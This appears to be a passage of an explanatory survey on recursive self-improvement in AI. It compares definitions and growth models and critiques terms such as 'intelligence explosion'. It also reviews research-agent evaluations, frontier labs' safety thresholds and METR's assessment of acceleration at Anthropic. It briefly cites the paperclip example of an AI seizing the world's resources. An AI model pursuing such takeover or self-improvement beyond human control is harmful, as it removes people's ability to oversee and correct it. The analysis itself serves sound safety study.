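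| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to keep speeding up AI progress with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs | How long it lasts |
| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities become infinite in finite time | How to measure capabilities |

Self-sustaining acceleration requires a feedback loop, but acceleration and automatability do not require each other. Progress could slow even if AI did all the research, because each discovery might be much harder than the last. Progress could also keep accelerating while people still did part of the work.

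The condition for acceleration follows from a short piece of algebra. Let A be the efficiency of a laboratory's algorithms and Ȧ the speed at which it rises, so that the growth rate is Ȧ/A. Suppose that a 1% rise in A raises Ȧ by E%. The top of the fraction then rises by E% and the bottom by 1%, so the growth rate changes by about (E − 1)%. It goes up only if E is greater than 1. With C for the capability of the AI models, E has two parts:

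E = (direct effect of A on Ȧ) + (effect of C on Ȧ) × (effect of A on C)

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, and 1% better algorithms make models 2% more capable. If each 1% of capability speeds up research by 0.25%, E is 0.4 + 0.25 × 2, or 0.9, and growth gradually fades. If models become more useful to researchers and the 0.25% rises to 0.35%, E is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

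To compare this with data, the paper rearranges the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

The paper puts the first factor, the return on research effort, at 1, based on estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each roughly triple every year. The third factor is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index per unit of progress, where one unit multiplies efficiency by about 2.7. The second factor therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, which is the 15% threshold. The 9% estimate of its actual value comes from Anthropic staff who reported a fourfold gain in output over a period when models' scores rose by 16 points. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 by 16 gives 0.087, or about 9%.

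Small changes to these inputs reverse the result. The paper also lists an estimate of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, which would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so that 9% would be enough. But the 9% depends on a fourfold gain, which the paper considers very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only 4%. Research effort may also have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but it cannot yet establish whether the industry has passed the threshold. The two METR researchers say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

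Acceleration could also be narrow or brief. AI might keep getting better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without getting much better at other valuable work. Some parts of the process have limited room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can only become twice as efficient.

### A reproduction number for AI research

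Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from the study of epidemics. A disease spreads if each case leads to more than one new case. Burtsev asks whether each improvement in AI's research ability leads to more than enough further improvement to make up for the work getting harder:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much an improvement could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of this gain that survives until the next system is in use, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes the next improvement.

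Suppose a small step in capability could make research 10% more productive, but 40% of the gain is lost because ideas fail tests or wait for review, so the laboratory gets only 6%. If the same step makes further progress 8% harder, R is 6/8, or 0.75, and the effects of the improvement die away. If the laboratory then speeds up its reviews so that 90% of the gain survives, R rises to 9/8, or about 1.13, and the effects grow, even though the models are no more intelligent than before. Burtsev therefore ties the start of self-amplifying RSI to this ratio and not to any level of intelligence. People can remain in the loop as long as they do not lose too much of the gain.

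In the basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing R, so rapid progress does not prove self-amplification. A laboratory with R above 1 may still look ordinary at first. With an R of 1.13, the extra effect of an improvement grows by at most 13% in each development cycle, or about 27% a year if a cycle takes six months.

The loop can also run between companies. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published papers or shared tools. Neither would amplify its gains alone, but their combined R is 1.1. A definition of RSI that covers only a single company would exclude this case.

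Burtsev acknowledges that the condition is closely related to the one for self-sustaining acceleration. Both are hard to check in practice, because existing tests do not yet show how much a gain in AI's research ability speeds up the next round of development.

### One laboratory under every definition

If AI doubles the speed of research at a laboratory where people still set the goals, the laboratory makes two years of progress on its algorithms in one. Algorithms that used to become three times as efficient each year now become nine times as efficient. Computing power still grows fourfold a year, so the two together grow 36-fold a year instead of 12-fold.

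| Definition | Does the case count? | What further fact would decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| RSI as any feedback | Yes | None, if AI really caused the speed-up |
| Clark's prosaic RSI | Perhaps | Whether this speed-up helps to produce the next one |
| RSI as faster-than-exponential growth | Unknown | Whether the growth rate keeps rising after the doubling |
| RSI as Lambert summarises it | No | Whether the loop could close, with bigger gains each round and no growing friction |
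| RSI as full autonomy (Favaro and Clark) | No | Whether AI could set the goals and build a successor without people |
| RSI in the narrow sense (Lermen) | Not as described | Whether the AI rewrote the algorithm it was running |
| Open-ended RSI (Chen, Wang and Qu) | No | Whether the system changed its own standards with no human review |
| ASARA | Not as described | Whether AI could replace any of the remote researchers |
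| Software intelligence explosion | Unknown | How far software alone would take the models |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Unknown | Whether progress would keep speeding up with staff and computing power frozen |
| Burtsev's R above 1 | Unknown | The values of a, χ and σ over several development cycles |

Capability scores alone would not settle any of the unknown cases. A rival whose researchers got no help from AI could also reach 36-fold growth if its algorithms improved threefold a year and its computing power grew twelvefold, so the two laboratories might look the same from outside.

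Even if the doubling is measured accurately, its significance depends on how much more capable the models had to become to produce it. In the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, the threshold is a 15% rise in research effort per point on the Epoch index. If the models gained four points, research effort rose by about 17% per point, which is above the threshold, but if they gained five, it rose by about 14%, which is below.

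Another difficulty is deciding whether growth in computing power comes from outside the loop. In the basic model it does, so the test is what would happen if that growth stopped. The same paper has a larger model in which AI earns money that buys more chips, which makes the chips part of the loop. According to the paper, laboratories still get most of their money from outside investors rather than from revenue. If those investors pay because AI is improving quickly, it is hard to say whether their money comes from inside or outside the loop.

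## Do the terms obscure or mislead?

The imaginary laboratory that doubled its research speed had recursive self-improvement under one definition but not under another. An agreed definition would solve that problem, but some critics think the terms have a more basic one, because they make claims about AI sound better established than they are. This objection differs from Hanson's complaint in 2008 that hardly anyone had tested the concepts, since a word can mislead people even when the idea behind it is sound.

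### Names that assume success

The oldest form of this complaint comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) wrote that AI had always been on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of "crackpottery". He ridiculed three mistakes that AI researchers kept making. Ireson-Paine, in a later article about the paper with the same title, reports that McDermott admitted making them himself.

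One of the mistakes was the "wishful mnemonic". Programmers name the parts of a program to remind themselves what each part is for. Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* explains that a name such as UNDERSTAND or BELIEVE is wishful if nobody has shown that the part does what the word means. McDermott proposed using a meaningless name such as G0034 instead. The program would run the same way, but its author would have to persuade people that G0034 understood something.

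The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the idea in her 2021 paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* and extended it to the names of tests. Beating people on a data set named for "reading comprehension" doesn't show that a program reads better than they do.

Systems that do AI research often have names of this kind, such as "Agent Laboratory" and "AI Scientist". According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), three manuscripts from the second version of AI Scientist were submitted for anonymous review at a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Fewer people would have taken this result as a sign that machines can do science if the program had been called "workshop paper generator".

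"Self-improving" can mislead in the same way. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent rewrites its own code, and the system keeps the versions that score well on coding tests. Parts of the search that produces and selects those versions never change, so the term describes the agent better than the whole system.

McDermott's charge applies less well to the early vocabulary, because he was criticising names for parts of existing programs, whereas "seed AI" named a design that nobody had built. Yudkowsky also chose "optimization process" to stop readers from picturing a human mind, and McDermott had suggested meaningless names like G0034 for much the same reason. But "intelligence", "self" and "explosion" are ordinary words with strong associations, and companies now use them to describe working products, so the charge is stronger in 2026 than it would have been in 2000.

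### Is there one scale?

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. In the interview *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he objected that the term "intelligence explosion" relies on an implicit definition of intelligence. The term suggests that a brain has an amount of intelligence that engineers can raise without changing anything else. Chollet compared this to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. He thought that octopuses and people were each specialised in being what they are, and that "general" intelligence did not exist.

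He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. Suppose a coin has landed heads a thousand times in a row. Among all possible sequences that begin this way, exactly half continue with tails, so no method of predicting the next flip has an advantage. This use of the theorem "profoundly annoyed" the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who considered the theorem trivial because it concerns random problems.

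Yudkowsky made a similar point at greater length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The world isn't random, so some methods work in far more of the situations it contains than others do. He illustrated this with rules for predicting coin flips. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and bad for most others. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from the M heads and N tails seen so far:

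chance of heads next = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 73 heads and 27 tails, Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at 74/102, or about 73%, and it would have adapted just as well to a coin that landed heads 7% of the time. But if the coin repeats heads, tails, tails forever, the rule's estimate approaches one third and never reflects the pattern, which a person would notice. In this sense the person is a more general predictor than Laplace's rule, which is more general than the fixed rule.

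This is a good answer to the theorem, but it only ranks the person as more general than Laplace's rule. It doesn't show whether the person is twice or a thousand times as general, and an argument about explosive growth requires a measure of how much generality increases.

There may also be no single way to rank many systems by ability. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others. Suppose one model scores 90 at coding and 20 at choosing experiments, and its successor scores 60 at both. The average rises from 55 to 60 if the two skills count equally, but falls from 72.5 to 60 if coding counts three times as much. Whether the change is an "improvement" depends on the weights, so the word is unclear unless the writer states them.

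Yudkowsky did not think much depended on the word "intelligence". He wrote that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses do not, and that anyone who dislikes calling this an intelligence gap can "call it what you like". This is a fair reply about danger, because people can see a large difference in power without measuring it. It helps less with claims about growth in intelligence, because you need a scale to tell whether each gain is larger than the last.

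The same problem affected their argument about history. Chollet wrote that civilisation improves its own problem-solving but has made only linear progress. He thought physics, for example, had advanced roughly as much in 1950–2000 as in 1900–1950. Yudkowsky replied that a graph of world economic output refuted Chollet, but broadly agreed that recent science had progressed linearly, which he blamed on human bureaucracies. Output can grow exponentially while discoveries arrive at a steady rate, so the graph did not settle whether Chollet was right about problem-solving.

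### Technical in name only?

William Benzon, who writes the blog New Savanna, complains more bluntly that the terms have no real technical meaning. In *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026), he calls them "only nominally technical". He has doubts about "intelligence" and more about "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence". Lermen, by contrast, thinks people misuse "recursive self-improvement" but believes it has a correct meaning.

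Benzon's most useful question is how an AI would work out which code to write. He wonders whether people imagine it looking at its own code from outside, as a programmer does, and what that could mean for a language model. A language model would learn little from reading the short program that runs it, because its ability lies in its weights.

The rest of the post is a conversation with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote most of the argument that the idea is incoherent because Gödel's theorem about unprovable truths prevents a system from fully analysing itself. But a system doesn't need to know every truth about itself to improve. It can change a copy of itself, test it and keep whatever works. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also has precise rules for rewriting itself within Gödel's limits, so the idea is coherent. MIRI's reply to Chollet mentions a standard response to Gödel-based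 arguments that general AI is impossible, which is to ask why they don't rule out humans too.

Bostrom, Burtsev, and Cunningham and colleagues all give formulas, so Benzon's complaint about missing definitions is also wrong if taken literally. It is more accurate about how people use the terms in public. People who announce that RSI has begun have rarely estimated any of the quantities in those formulas, but the term still makes their claim sound like the result of a measurement.

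### Whose improvement is it?

In November 2026 the writer Salvaggio asked what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Part of his answer concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which a model attempts problems that a program can mark automatically. Training then makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. Salvaggio credits this method with many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. The gains are real, but they depend on a source of marks, and he doubts that a model can yet supply equally good marks for every part of its own development.

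The term "self-improvement" can mislead because it suggests that nothing outside the models is necessary. Suppose a model writes practice questions and marks the answers to train its successor. The old model gives itself 60 and the successor 75. The company then has the successor do the marking, and the successor gives the old model 74 and itself 76. The gain is now 2 points instead of 15, and somebody needs a standard outside both models to decide which figure to believe.

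Whether an AI system counts as self-improving also depends on what the "self" includes. If it is one set of weights, training a successor does not improve it, because the old weights stay the same. A whole company, however, has been improving itself for as long as it has existed, mostly through the work of its staff. Someone can cite the company as evidence of self-improvement and then talk as if the model were doing it alone.

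This confusion does less damage to the argument about growth than it seems to. Good's machine designed a different machine, Yampolskiy questioned the word "self" in 2015, and Burtsev's ratio can exceed 1 in a loop that runs between two companies. None of these three accounts depends on a single thing that persists and improves. The word "self" matters much more to claims about control, because it implies that people have become unnecessary.

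### A test of open-ended research

Salvaggio relies on the study by Kirgis and colleagues to show that AI systems lack what they would need to improve themselves exponentially. Kirgis and colleagues wanted a test that was broader than benchmarks with a fixed score and more reliable than anonymous peer review. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and report only the acceptances.

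Kirgis and colleagues call their method a "shadow evaluation". They give an AI agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result as conference reviewers. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question. The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one on the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other on detecting when a model built for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built to handle.

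Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments and web access. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the other paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help, except for one bug in their harness that people had to fix. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

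The agents then abandoned those ideas after small, weak experiments. One had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and they mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When the team repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent spent it all in just over two days but failed in most of the same ways.

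A smaller experiment in the study comes closer to recursive self-improvement because an AI tried to improve AI agents, though it was one informal attempt. After some trial runs, the researchers asked another model, Claude Fable 5, to read the logs and improve the agents' harness. It made broad changes based on a single case, and none seemed to fix the underlying problems.

The main result comes from only two research questions. The graders had already answered those questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Nobody gave human researchers the same six days, so the study doesn't show how well people would have done. The team discloses that some of its core members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. It also acknowledges that AI could speed up AI development without doing open-ended research of this kind.

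The study is decent early evidence that agents available in mid-2026 could not do the whole job of an AI researcher, which RSI in the sense of full autonomy would require. It does not show whether "self" has a clear meaning. Salvaggio's question would have remained open even if both papers had scored 6, because the agents were studying other systems. The study also suggests that the term "AI research" covers at least two abilities, engineering and judgement, and that an agent can have much more of one than the other.

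Salvaggio also overstates the result in places. He writes that the agents did not take feedback, but one of them ran a series of stronger experiments because its reviewer had demanded them. He quotes a sentence about what agents cannot "hill-climb their way into" as a hypothesis that the results support, but it comes from the study's introduction, where it explains what narrow benchmarks leave out. Critics' metaphors can mislead too. Salvaggio describes the agents as machines repeating themselves into a microphone until the sound breaks down, but the GPT-5.6 agent spent most of its time trying different hypotheses.

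### Words that change meaning halfway

In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who works on the risks and governance of AI, said that most arguments for catastrophic AI accidents relied on "fuzzy, abstract concepts like optimization power or general intelligence or goals" and on toy examples. In the best-known example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Garfinkel thought such concepts had some force but found it unclear how much evidence they provided.

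A vague word is most misleading when its meaning changes partway through an argument. One common argument, in short, is that people dominate chimpanzees because people are more intelligent, AI will be more intelligent than people, and so AI could dominate people. In the first step, "intelligence" includes what people achieve with thousands of years of shared knowledge and tools, but in the second it often means what a single system can do on tests. *The intelligence explosion revisited*, a 2018 paper on Bostrom's argument, uses "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for a more general ability to solve problems, for instance with technology.

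Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet moves between the two. He points out that somebody in 1517 would not have recognised an air conditioner's design as a good way to cool a house, because nobody then knew the physics behind it. He then describes the gap between people and chimpanzees as similar but much larger. But people in 1517 had essentially the same brains as people in 2017, so the gap between them is one of techne, whereas chimpanzees also have different brains from ours. The conclusion about AI could still be right, but it needs the extra premise that an AI could quickly learn or build the techne it lacked. Yudkowsky does give reasons to believe this, such as an AI's ability to absorb the internet.

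*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) separates two other ideas that people often treat as one. "Sudden emergence" means that AGI appears abruptly, and "explosive aftermath" means that its abilities jump soon after it appears. AI could take twenty years to reach the human level and then far surpass it within a month, or it could reach the human level overnight and then stop improving. "Foom" and "hard takeoff" can suggest both ideas, so evidence for one can seem to support the other.

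Garfinkel did not regard his criticisms as decisive. They addressed the published case, and he said that many more arguments were still unpublished and that he could not judge how compelling they were. He was also fairly optimistic about AI safety as a field to work in. He thought too few sceptics had examined the published case point by point, and Thorstad's later criticism of the singularity hypothesis is one attempt to do so.

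### In defence of new words

McDermott himself provided part of the defence when he wrote that AI researchers were rightly proud of exploring "weird ideas", because this was the only way to make progress. He added at the end of the paper that people in other fields would turn out to have "equally bad faults". New ideas also need names, usually before anyone understands the things being named. The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined "gene" in 1909, decades before biologists knew what genes were made of.

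When the word "gene" was introduced, breeders could already count how often a trait appeared among the offspring of a cross, so observations limited what the word could mean. Until recently, nobody had a self-improving AI to observe, so each writer could adjust the meaning of "recursive self-improvement" without contradicting any data.

Vague terms can still become more precise. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* separates discontinuous progress from fast but continuous progress, two possibilities that "takeoff" had often blurred together. Garfinkel warned about a different kind of change, "justification drift", in which a community remains just as interested in AI risk while its reasons keep changing. He thought members of such a community should check whether they are reasoning backwards from the conclusion.

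One test of whether new wording sharpens an idea or lets it drift is whether it is easier to prove wrong than the old wording. Self-sustaining acceleration does well on this test, because estimates could show that the loop is too weak. Yudkowsky's own change is less convincing. By 2017 he preferred to discuss "capability gain", meaning how a system's power grows with more resources and further optimization, and treated recursive self-improvement as only one part of the question. He cited AlphaGo Zero's three days of learning Go as fast progress without anything like a seed AI. The broader term fits that evidence, but it is harder to prove wrong because it rules out less.

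### The argument without the words

McDermott's remedy works for arguments as well as programs. Here is the case for an intelligence explosion without "intelligence", "recursive", "self" or "explosion":

AI systems do some of the work of developing AI systems. When they get better at it, the next systems arrive sooner or improve more, and those systems are better still at the work. After enough rounds, AI systems can do almost everything far better than people can.

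The last sentence follows only if at least eight further claims are true. The table shows which word makes each claim easy to overlook and whether people who use the vocabulary had already stated it.

| Premise | Word that hides it | Had its users stated it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do every part of the work that limits progress, including choosing what to try | self | Yes. Favaro and Clark make full autonomy part of their definition |
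| The tests used to choose new systems reward real ability | improvement | Seldom. Chen, Wang and Qu discuss it in 2026 |
| A better system is also better at developing the next one | recursive | Yes. Yudkowsky required it of "strong" self-improvement in 2002 |
| Gains outpace the growing difficulty of the work | explosion | Yes. Chalmers and Bostrom discuss it, though Good took it for granted |
| Chips, electricity and slow experiments do not hold the work back | self | Partly. Yudkowsky mentioned hardware limits in 1999 |
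| No ceiling lies just above human ability | explosion | Yes. Good considered one in 1962 |
| Skill at developing AI brings skill at most other things | intelligence | Seldom as a separate claim. Good built it into his definition |
| Nobody stops the work | explosion | Yes. Chalmers made an exception for bans and wars |

The people who developed the vocabulary had therefore stated most of the premises, often long before critics raised them. Someone who knows only the phrase "recursive self-improvement" could infer hardly any of them from it. Users of the terms seldom stated two of the premises separately, one about tests and one about other skills. Both depend on treating ability as a single quantity, which makes Chollet's charge the most serious of the five, even though his theorem did not support it.

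The study of open-ended research bears on the first two premises. The agents were poor at choosing what to try next. Their own AI reviewer rejected every draft, but both papers deserved rejection, so Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether it recognised bad research or would have rejected anything. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight.

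The argument is still imprecise without the four words, because the restated version repeatedly uses "better", which, like "improvement", leaves open which abilities count and who measures them. Listing the premises can also make the argument look weaker than it is, because readers may treat them as independent. If the eight premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be only about 17%. The actual chance could be much higher because the premises are related. For example, an AI with the judgement to choose good research directions would probably also be good at many other things.

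## How do definitions decide whether a safety threshold has been crossed?

A company has to say what "better" means before it can enforce a limit on self-improving AI, even though it can argue about the subject without doing so. Most leading AI companies have safety policies with thresholds for dangerous abilities and plans for stronger safeguards on models that reach them. To write a threshold for self-improvement, a company has to decide which progress counts, what to compare it with, how much of it AI must cause and how long it must last.

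These choices mattered in November 2026. On the 9th, Anthropic published a system card (a document describing a model and its tests) for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it wrote that it did not consider the model to have met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the investor filing is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

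### From an explosion to a number

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, reserved its highest risk level, "Critical", for a model that could "conduct AI research fully autonomously", for example by finding and validating a twofold gain in computing efficiency. OpenAI's reason, in Good's vocabulary, was that such a model could set off an intelligence explosion, which it described as a runaway process of self-improvement. The example falls far short of that. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a twofold gain is less than eight months of ordinary progress, and one gain does not show that the next will come sooner.

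The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made self-improvement a separate category. A model is "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It is "Critical" if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI accepts as a sign of this either an agent that is better at research than human scientists, or a gain as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

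The speed test does not match the definition. If people still chose every research direction but AI help let them finish a new generation of models every four weeks, OpenAI would have crossed its threshold for "fully automated" research without fully automating it. A speed test makes sense as a safety limit, since very fast progress is hard to keep safe whoever directs it, but it gives "recursive self-improvement" two meanings in the same sentence of the policy.

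Google DeepMind no longer uses a number to illustrate its threshold for accelerated AI progress. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, gave the example of a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress. The 2025 wording refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with a separate threshold for AI that can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that an acceleration was "substantial" if the company disagreed.

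Anthropic's threshold has used a factor of two since October 2024, but the company has changed what must double. That month's version of its Responsible Scaling Policy set the threshold at making two years of progress in one, at the average rate between early 2018 and early 2024. It measured progress in effective compute, as Davidson did in estimating takeoff speed. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in one meant an increase of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

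Under the policy in force since July 2026, the threshold can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, which Zinner reports as two years of progress at the baseline pace happening in one. The table compares the speed tests.

| Policy | Speed-up | Compared with | AI's part in it | Duration |
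|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 ("Critical") | 5 times | 2024 | The model causes it | Several months |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Substantially" | "Historical rates" | People have used AI to accelerate AI development | Not specified |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 2 times | Average of 2018–2024 | AI causes it | One year, observed or projected |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 2 times | The fastest extended pace without significant AI help, and the pace expected without it | Plausibly a substantial part | Observed or expected, and likely to speed up further |

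A laboratory moving at three times its old pace could therefore be over Anthropic's limit and well under OpenAI's "Critical" speed test.

### What two years in one would take

Anthropic notes in its policy that doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. The imaginary laboratory that doubled its research speed did not double its pace of progress. Its total growth rose from 12-fold to 36-fold a year, but two years at the old rate would have given 144-fold growth, so it fitted only about 1.4 years of the old progress into one year. If its computing power still grew fourfold a year, its algorithms would have to improve 36-fold in a year to meet the threshold, which would take research more than three times as fast as before.

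Capability has no natural scale, and counting in years also avoids part of that problem. If a model's score rises by 20 points in a year, and the old trend would have taken two years to rise that much, the gain counts as two years of progress. Converting the scores to another scale, such as their logarithms, doesn't change the date when the old trend reaches the new model's score, so the gain still counts as two years. But somebody has to extend the old trend into a period when it no longer held, and decide which tests go into the score.

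The choice of baseline can also change the answer. Suppose a laboratory's scores rose by 8, 8 and 14 points in three successive years without much help from AI, then by 22 points this year. This year's gain is 2.2 times the earlier average but about 1.6 times the largest earlier gain. If the threshold were twice the baseline, the laboratory would cross it using the average but not the best year. Anthropic's 2024 policy used an average.

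### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether any company has reached such a speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, including scores for unreleased Anthropic models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

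In return for this access, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full report might not have settled the argument.

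METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It is less certain of its broader judgement that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

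The estimate moves a good deal with the choice of models and method:

| Models or method | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times |
| Estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Estimate in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

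The two system-card figures come from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, and the last two rows come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR's figure is higher than Haiku 5.5's because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Somebody who counts only public models can still argue that Mythos was a jump and that the pace otherwise hardly changed. For a safety threshold, it makes more sense to count the unreleased models, because those are the ones Anthropic uses for its research.

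METR suggests that the ratio drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR's baseline also differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy, which requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress made without much AI help. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautions that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, the ratio that matters for the policy could be well below 1.9.

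The confidence interval includes 2, so the measurement alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. At 1.9, a company that acts only when its best estimate reaches 2 would still be waiting, while one that acts as soon as 2 is plausible would already have acted.

### How much of the speed-up is AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. At that share, a policy that required AI alone to double the pace would not be triggered until the total reached 2.25 times the old pace. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the acceleration,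 and AI's share would clearly meet that requirement even if METR's guess is some way off.

Anthropic's staff gave a much larger number for their own work. In informal Slack polls and interviews, people using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. That is double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

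Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report, thinks a number of this size is about right. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she starts from the same point as Anthropic's policy, that better algorithms are only one source of progress. For overall progress to double while computing power grows at its old rate, she estimates that algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, a simple model is:

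research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. She then raises the figure to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep the pace constant.

Her figure of ten and the staff's figure of twelve support each other less than they seem to, because the square in her calculation comes from assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour had an exponent of two-thirds instead of a half, tripling output would take about five times the labour. With an exponent of one-third, it would take 27 times. Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but her calculation does show that a large gain for individual researchers is compatible with only a doubling for the company.

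Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. The blog thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The index is more relevant to whether AI is replacing researchers than to whether it has doubled the pace of research. If Claude led a quarter of the projects and each took as long as it had under a person, the index would be about 25% but research would be no faster. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

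### Had Anthropic crossed the line?

METR had already criticised Anthropic's argument about this risk. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed there was very little danger that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that argument in May and thought the staff survey behind it provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

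METR's more important objection was that the argument addressed only full automation and missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before that point. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report's evidence alone. It eventually agreed because other evidence had accumulated since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on private material, such as internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration, so the public could check little of it.

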